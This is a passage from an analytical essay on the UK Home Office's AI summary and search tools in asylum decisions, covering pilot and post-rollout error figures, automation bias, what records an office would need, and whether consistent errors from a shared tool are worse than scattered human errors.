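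The pilots couldn't measure joint error because each claim got only one decision. Outsiders can't easily learn more from the evaluation either, because the Information Commissioner upheld the Home Office's refusal to release further information about it (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

### What happened after the pilots

In its note, the Home Office recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools continuously in the early stages and fully evaluating them afterwards. It gave all adjudicators the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026.

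In April 2026, an MP asked what the Home Office knew about the tools' error rates. The minister, Norris, replied on 20 April with figures from the 2024 pilots and said the Cabinet Office's evaluation team had agreed the methods. The summary tool went live a week later. The next day, Norris said that experts were still testing the search tool and staff could report errors to a dedicated inbox. The same approach for the summary tool was still "being set out". By August, testing of the search tool had stopped, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

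Norris was also asked how the department kept inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching adjudicators, and described general quality checks but no screening like the pilot's. If nobody now removes the faulty summaries, the pilot's finding on quality applies to a safer process than the one in use.

Open Rights Group found that, after the rollout, experts checked only about 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. EIN counts 203 summaries checked out of an estimated 70,000 cases. It reports that 22 per cent failed an initial assessment and that 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed.

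Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, puts the same result at 45 failures and 139 passes, which leaves 19 summaries unaccounted for. The 45 failures match EIN's 22 per cent, but both accounts are second-hand. Open Rights Group's investigation relied on letters and answers from ministers and on freedom of information replies, and the Home Office has not published the sampling results or the marking form.

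It is also unclear how the two stages relate. If the second stage was a recheck, about 15 per cent of the 203 summaries failed in the end, but if its 30 failures were additional to the first 45, the total was 37 per cent. Open Rights Group calls the figures of 22 and 15 per cent significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent. If the sample was random, the lower figure has a margin of error of only about 5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain even the smaller difference. But the experts in 2026 may have used a stricter standard than the specialists in 2024, so the tool hasn't necessarily got worse.

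The 0.3 per cent is less damning than it sounds, because a random sample of 203 would estimate the overall failure rate to within about 6 percentage points, however many summaries there were in total. But it would provide very little information about small groups. A nationality that made up 2 per cent of claims would have about four summaries in the sample. Even if the tool misrepresented every interview from that nationality, the overall failure rate would rise by at most 2 points.

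The definition of failure matters more. Illingworth reports that an omission can't cause a summary to fail. If that is right, the check misses the errors that adjudicators are least likely to notice, and the true share of faulty summaries is probably higher than reported. The feedback inbox, which Illingworth says had received seven reports, has the same weakness because staff can report only the faults they see.

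Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools save time. It found that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. Staffing, priorities and the mix of claims may all have changed, so these figures don't show that the summary tool slowed anyone down.

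Claims of improvement would need the same caution. By the inspectors' count, the share of decisions with satisfactory scores rose from 45 per cent in the year to March 2024 to 51 per cent the following year, before the search tool's general release. Someone comparing scores before and after the release could easily credit the tool with a trend that had started without it.

### Does reading the transcript solve the problem?

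The government's main defence is that people still make the decisions. In June 2026, Norris told Parliament that AI doesn't decide asylum claims but provides information that can "further inform choices". Adjudicators must read all the evidence, and quality checkers ask whether they considered every document.

Neither rule guarantees close reading, and reading a transcript is a different task from checking a summary against it. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, says caseworkers don't have to verify the AI's output against the source.

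Working conditions make close reading less likely. In the inspectorate's July 2025 survey of 252 adjudicators, 84 per cent said senior managers prioritised quantity, 2 per cent said quality and 11 per cent said both. Forty-four per cent had received no mentoring. Adjudicators who left had typically stayed for about 11 months, so the office has relatively few experienced staff. In the mammography experiment, experienced people were best at resisting wrong advice.

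Tuckett's report has only one paragraph about AI, which describes the technology as "in its infancy" in asylum casework and the search tool as varying in effectiveness and reliability. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although managers said they had dealt with this.

In the survey, 95 adjudicators had used the search tool, 6 the summary tool and 38 some other AI tool. Unofficial use of other tools could spoil a future evaluation. If adjudicators in the group "without AI" ask ChatGPT about Eritrea, they may pick up the same errors as colleagues using the official tool. The two groups would then look alike, and the Home Office might conclude that its tool had done no harm.

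The inspectorate also found two gaps in the feedback that might expose such errors. First, the Home Office had been unable to send appeal results back to decision-making units since it changed its casework system, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Second, appeals don't reveal wrongful grants, which may be common. In a small exercise in 2025, the department's own casework team examined 47 grants and found that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision. A tool that made adjudicators too generous would add to a problem that the office rarely measures.

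### Other tools and the duty to monitor

Tools in other countries would need different tests. Officials can sometimes check the German dialect software's estimate later against a reliable identity document. These checks would give an error rate for some speakers, but they wouldn't show whether the software's mistakes affect decisions.

The Dutch case matcher is harder to evaluate because it is meant to make decisions more consistent. If adjudicators who use it follow old files more closely, it is working as intended, but the old decisions may have been wrong. An evaluator would have to test whether the tool finds cases that experts consider relevant, and whether adjudicators repeat known mistakes from the files it finds.

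British law may already require better evidence. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises advice that Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers. The barristers argue that the Home Office could breach its duty to inform itself properly before it acts (the duty of inquiry) if it doesn't adequately assess the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions and the risk of bias.

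The barristers also cite the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. The Home Office says its equality assessments show it complied, but it hasn't published them. Their opinion isn't a court ruling, and a duty to investigate a tool wouldn't necessarily require an experiment that measures shared error.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about over-reliance. It classifies many systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, and Article 14 requires that they be designed to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on their output. Awareness is useful, but in the studies described earlier, warnings alone didn't reliably protect clinicians from bad advice.

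Letting applicants check the summaries of their interviews would cost very little. The barristers argue that applicants have a right to see these summaries, and an applicant is probably the person most likely to notice that an arrest is missing from the summary. Norris says the Home Office currently gives applicants no details of the tools it uses.

### What an office would need to record

An office can't reconstruct most of the evidence later. A language model may produce a different summary next time, and an updated search tool may draw on different country notes. For each claim, the office should record at least the following.

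| What to record | What it allows the office to do |
|---|---|
| How and when it assigned the claim, with an anonymous code for each interviewer and adjudicator | Compare grant rates on similar caseloads |
| Nationality, language, ground of claim, sex, age, vulnerability and legal representation | Look for errors that affect one class of people |
| Whether the adjudicator had the tool and opened it, and any other AI used | Compare people who really did and didn't use AI |
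| Model version, prompt version and date of the country documents | Link a change in errors to a change in the tool |
| The exact question and output | Check the output against its sources later |
| When the adjudicator opened the summary and the transcript, and for how long | Look for signs of over-reliance |
| The adjudicator's view before seeing the output, then the final decision and reasons | Separate mistakes copied from the AI from those already made |
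| Errors and omissions that reviewers found, and whether they had seen the AI output | Measure errors without using reviewers whom the same output may have misled |
| Whether the applicant appealed, the result and ground, any new evidence and any AI used on appeal | Find reversals with a common cause |

The Home Office already logs every question that adjudicators put to the tool, according to Norris. But Tuckett found that it had still not met a 2023 recommendation to collect data routinely on vulnerability and protected characteristics such as race and religion. Without that data, it would struggle to tell whether bad summaries were concentrated in the cases of, say, torture survivors or members of one church.

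Norris has said the department is also working on an assistant to help caseworkers write letters. The office would need to keep both the AI's draft and the final letter so that reviewers could see what the adjudicator had changed. Without the drafts, reviewers might mistake an AI error repeated in fifty refusal letters for a conclusion that fifty adjudicators had reached independently.

These records would contain very sensitive information about applicants, so the office should restrict who can see them. It should also keep adjudicators' reading times from their line managers. Tuckett found 311 adjudicators on performance management plans, and people who fear for their jobs would soon learn to inflate their reading times by leaving the transcript open while they read the summary.

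## Is a consistent error worse than a scattered one?

Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 claims that ought to succeed, and each wrongly refuses 200 of them. In the first office, the mistakes come from 20 adjudicators with different blind spots. In the second, they all come from one faulty summary tool. If there were no appeals and no checks on the decisions, each office would leave 200 people without protection. Some people would still prefer the second office because it treats similar claims alike.

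### Equal treatment

In 1940 the US Attorney General, Robert Jackson, told Congress that it was "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend on which judge heard the case. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues quote the remark, and most people would probably agree. Two sisters who fled the same militia shouldn't get different asylum decisions because a clerk assigned their cases to different judges.

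But suppose an adjudicator has already wrongly refused the first sister. Refusing the second would make them equal only by putting both in danger. Peters, in *Foolish Consistency*, argues that consistency between decisions has no value of its own. Peters is writing about precedent, the practice of following earlier court decisions, and accepts that it can be worth having for its good effects, but rejects the idea that a court should ever do an injustice to match an earlier decision. That seems right here, because the first sister's complaint is that she deserved protection, and she would have the same complaint if she had no sister.

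Unequal treatment is still useful as a warning that somebody may have made a mistake. Two identical refusals give no such warning.

Peters also points out that courts multiply an error when they follow a wrong precedent. Following a good precedent multiplies correct decisions too. An AI aid can spread a mistake in much the same way, but lawyers can't challenge its summary if they never see it, whereas they can read a precedent and argue that it is wrong or doesn't apply.

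### Predictability and lenient judges

Consistency helps when decisions are mostly right. Lawyers can tell clients what to expect, and applicants have less reason to move to another city in search of a lenient judge, something people with money and good advice can do more easily.

Both effects can harm someone whom a faulty tool would wrongly refuse. If every lawyer knows that claims from members of one church fail, some members won't apply and others won't appeal. Counts of wrongful refusals would omit those who never applied. The lenient judge in another city may be the only one who would have decided the claim correctly. It's unfair that only some applicants can reach that judge, but making the judge as strict as everyone else wouldn't help the rest.

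### Finding one fault

A better argument for shared errors is that an office can correct them all at once by replacing the faulty tool. If the office has recorded which version each adjudicator used, it can also reopen the affected refusals.

The appeal rates from the earlier example give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose 400 applicants are wrongly refused and 60 per cent appeal. An independent appeal body overturns 70 per cent of the refusals it hears, while one that relies on the same faulty summary overturns 45 per cent. Scattered errors with an independent appeal then leave 232 people without protection, and the shared error leaves 292. If the office finds the fault and protects more than 60 of those 292 people, about one in five, the shared error will have done less harm. Correcting the fault also prevents further wrongful refusals, while the scattered errors continue.

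That target isn't demanding in principle, but meeting it depends on how soon somebody notices the error and who is still in the country by then. The tribunal's ruling against the Eritrean notes, for example, took more than a year. People who gave up on appealing may well have left by the time an office reopens their files, and reopening a file does little for someone who is already in prison.

The Eritrean fault was also unusually easy to notice because it affected a large nationality. The same fault in claims from members of a small church might go unnoticed for years. The prospect of a quick repair is therefore a fairly good reason to tolerate shared errors about large, well-recorded groups, but a poor reason to tolerate them about small groups.

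### The same people at every stage

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman consider shared errors in hiring and lending. They say an employer who rejects a good candidate for a silly reason, such as their shoelaces, doesn't wrong the candidate merely by being arbitrary. The employer has chosen badly, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. When many employers use the same tool, however, or different tools trained on the same data, the same person is rejected everywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a whole area of life needs a justification. There is none if the tool is arbitrary, and even a tool's usefulness to employers may not be enough.

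Their first claim doesn't carry over to asylum. They limit it to decisions without specified criteria, but refugee law specifies criteria, so even one arbitrary refusal wrongs the applicant. Their second claim applies more strongly to asylum than to hiring, because a rejected job candidate can try another employer, while a refused asylum applicant usually has to seek a new decision from the same state, through an appeal or a fresh claim.

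*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that most research evaluates hiring algorithms from the employer's point of view, although a person's chance of having a job depends on the decisions of many employers. An asylum system could make a similar mistake by auditing first decisions and appeals separately. Each stage might be 80 per cent accurate without anyone noticing that the same people were failing at both.

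Adjudicators' errors may also be more correlated for some groups than for others. In the theoretical model of *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), more correlated evaluations make outcomes more efficient, but inequality can grow if the correlation is stronger for one group. Suppose that adjudicators at first instance and on appeal would each wrongly refuse 20 per cent of all deserving applicants from each of two nationalities, and that everyone refused appeals. If the errors at the two stages are independent for one nationality and identical for the other, 4 per cent of deserving applicants from the first and 20 per cent from the second will be refused twice. A fairness check that compared only the 20 per cent error rates would find no difference between the groups.

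Creel and Hellman's remedy is to keep several models that perform about equally well but make different mistakes, and to pick one at random for each decision. Suppose Model 1 wrongly rejects Juan, Model 2 wrongly rejects Alice, and adjudicators always follow the model.

- If both stages use the same model, either Juan or Alice is certain to lose twice.
- If each stage picks a model at random, each of them has a one-in-four chance of losing twice.
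- If the first decision uses one model and the appeal uses the other, neither of them loses twice.

An asylum system therefore needs an appeal that doesn't repeat the first decision's mistakes. An appeal judge who works without AI might be as effective as a second model. The system doesn't need a lottery, which would bring back the luck that *Refugee Roulette* criticised.

Hedden and Raghavan describe another of Creel's arguments, based on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that rules are fair if nobody could reasonably reject them. People excluded by a shared system could reasonably reject it if a cheap, workable alternative would exclude fewer people, rather than just different ones. An independent appeal is such an alternative for deserving applicants, because refugee law sets no quota and accepting one applicant doesn't exclude another.

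### When a better algorithm makes the total worse

Holding the number of errors fixed leaves out the main reason for adopting an aid, which is that it might reduce errors. But Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a more accurate shared tool can still leave everyone worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

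If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire has to take the second name on the list. With its own list, it could often hire that list's first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove their result for cases where a list's first choice is better on average than its second, even when another equally accurate list puts someone else first. They also assume that the second firm does better when the first firm's list is less accurate, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

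Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
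|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a human | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and average 1.236, although they would have averaged 1.242 if both had kept their human evaluators.

The loss here is only about half a per cent, compared with about 4 per cent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates the second firm does better with the shared list than with a separate, equally accurate list.

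*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms that each choose the best advice for themselves still achieve at least half the highest possible total value, provided that every source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. (The earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) If the advice breaks that condition badly enough, the loss has no limit. An AI that consistently underrated one group might break it.

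Most of this doesn't apply to first decisions in asylum. The firms lose value because they compete for the same candidates, whereas an adjudicator who grants a claim takes nothing from a colleague. If each claim gets only one decision, an aid that cuts every adjudicator's error rate from 20 to 15 per cent removes a quarter of the office's errors, however similar the remaining errors are. Adjudicators also don't compete in choosing their tools, because one state chooses for all of them and can compare the alternatives first.

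The advantage of a fresh list carries over to appeals. Suppose every refused applicant appeals, and the state never appeals a grant. The next table compares two levels that err independently with two that share a more accurate aid and make identical mistakes.

| Per 100 deserving and 100 undeserving applicants | No aid, independent errors | Shared aid, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at each level | 20% | 15% |
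| Deserving applicants who lose twice | 4 | 15 |
| Undeserving applicants who win at either level | 36 | 15 |

The shared aid makes every decision more accurate, yet almost four times as many deserving people end up without protection. The errors needn't be identical for the number to rise. At an error rate of 15 per cent, any error correlation above about 0.14 means that more than 4 in 100 deserving people lose twice.

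The shared aid also prevents 21 wrongful grants, so it produces fewer wrong outcomes overall (30 compared with 40) and is the better choice if all errors count equally. Independent appeals are better only if a wrongful refusal is at least about twice as bad as a wrongful grant. If there were three times as many undeserving applicants, a wrongful refusal would have to be almost six times as bad. Many people would accept even that ratio when a refusal could lead to torture or death, especially since a state can sometimes withdraw protection it gave by mistake.

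### What uniformity costs

If we want to keep independent judgement, we have to accept some disagreement. Legomsky made this case in *Learning to live with unequal justice*, a response to *Refugee Roulette*. Legomsky argues that large disparities will persist as long as adjudicators are human, asylum arouses strong feelings, and no legislature can prescribe a result for every set of facts, and that sometimes we have to "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse".

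Legomsky favours modest reforms, such as providing lawyers, hiring more carefully, using larger panels and publishing grant rates, but expects them to narrow the gaps only slightly. Quotas for outcomes and punishments for wayward adjudicators might narrow the gaps dramatically, but Legomsky calls them especially bad ideas, mainly because adjudicators would lose their independence. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008) reports Legomsky's fear that politicians would fire the outliers. The recent firings and resignations of American immigration judges make that seem more plausible, although the figures don't show that grant rates were the reason.

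Miller and Rachmilevitch (2024) proved in *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* that, under standard assumptions about collective choice, no way of combining judges' preferences guarantees that a panel becomes more coherent whenever its judges do.

An AI aid could be either a modest reform or a direct control on decisions, in Legomsky's terms. A search tool resembles stronger support staff, which is one of the modest reforms. A tool that recommends outcomes comes close to a direct control if managers use it to see who departs from its recommendations.

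Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, describes the stronger measures that the US Social Security Administration tried on the judges who decide disability claims. In the 1970s it set monthly production quotas and planned special reviews for slow judges, but it modified the programme after judges sued. Congress ordered a new review in 1980, and the agency began screening every decision by judges who allowed more than 70 per cent of claims. At first it reviewed only their awards, arguing that claimants could already appeal denials and that studies had linked high allowance rates to high error rates.

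The judges' association sued again. By 1984 the agency had switched from targeting individual judges to using a random sample, and a court criticised the "untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness" that the targeting had created. The agency also failed to remove three slow judges. Taylor concludes that these efforts produced "significant controversy with limited results".

Reviewing only generous judges can reduce the spread by increasing wrongful refusals. Suppose five judges allow 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85 per cent of claims, and fear of review brings the top two down to 65. The variance falls by about two-thirds, from 200 to 64, while the average allowance rate falls from 65 to 59 per cent. If the extra refusals are wrong, a benefits agency can pay the claimants later, but an asylum office may have no way to make up for a wrongful deportation.

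Close supervision doesn't guarantee uniformity either. As Taylor notes, a supervisor must approve every decision by an American asylum officer, yet grant rates still differed widely between officers in the same office.

Taylor nevertheless thinks Legomsky goes too far in opposing performance reviews. Peer review and outside oversight could protect judges' independence, and somebody has to deal with judges who bully applicants. Taylor also sees no reason to expect independence alone to make decisions more consistent, and suggests moving the immigration courts out of the Justice Department and into a new agency that would supervise judges more closely.

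Accepting inconsistency also harms people, because independence protects a judge who refuses nearly everyone as much as it protects a generous one. Accepting it is easier to defend if people whom a strict judge wrongly refuses can get a second decision from someone who doesn't share the judge's assumptions. Providing lawyers would help more of them get that second decision.
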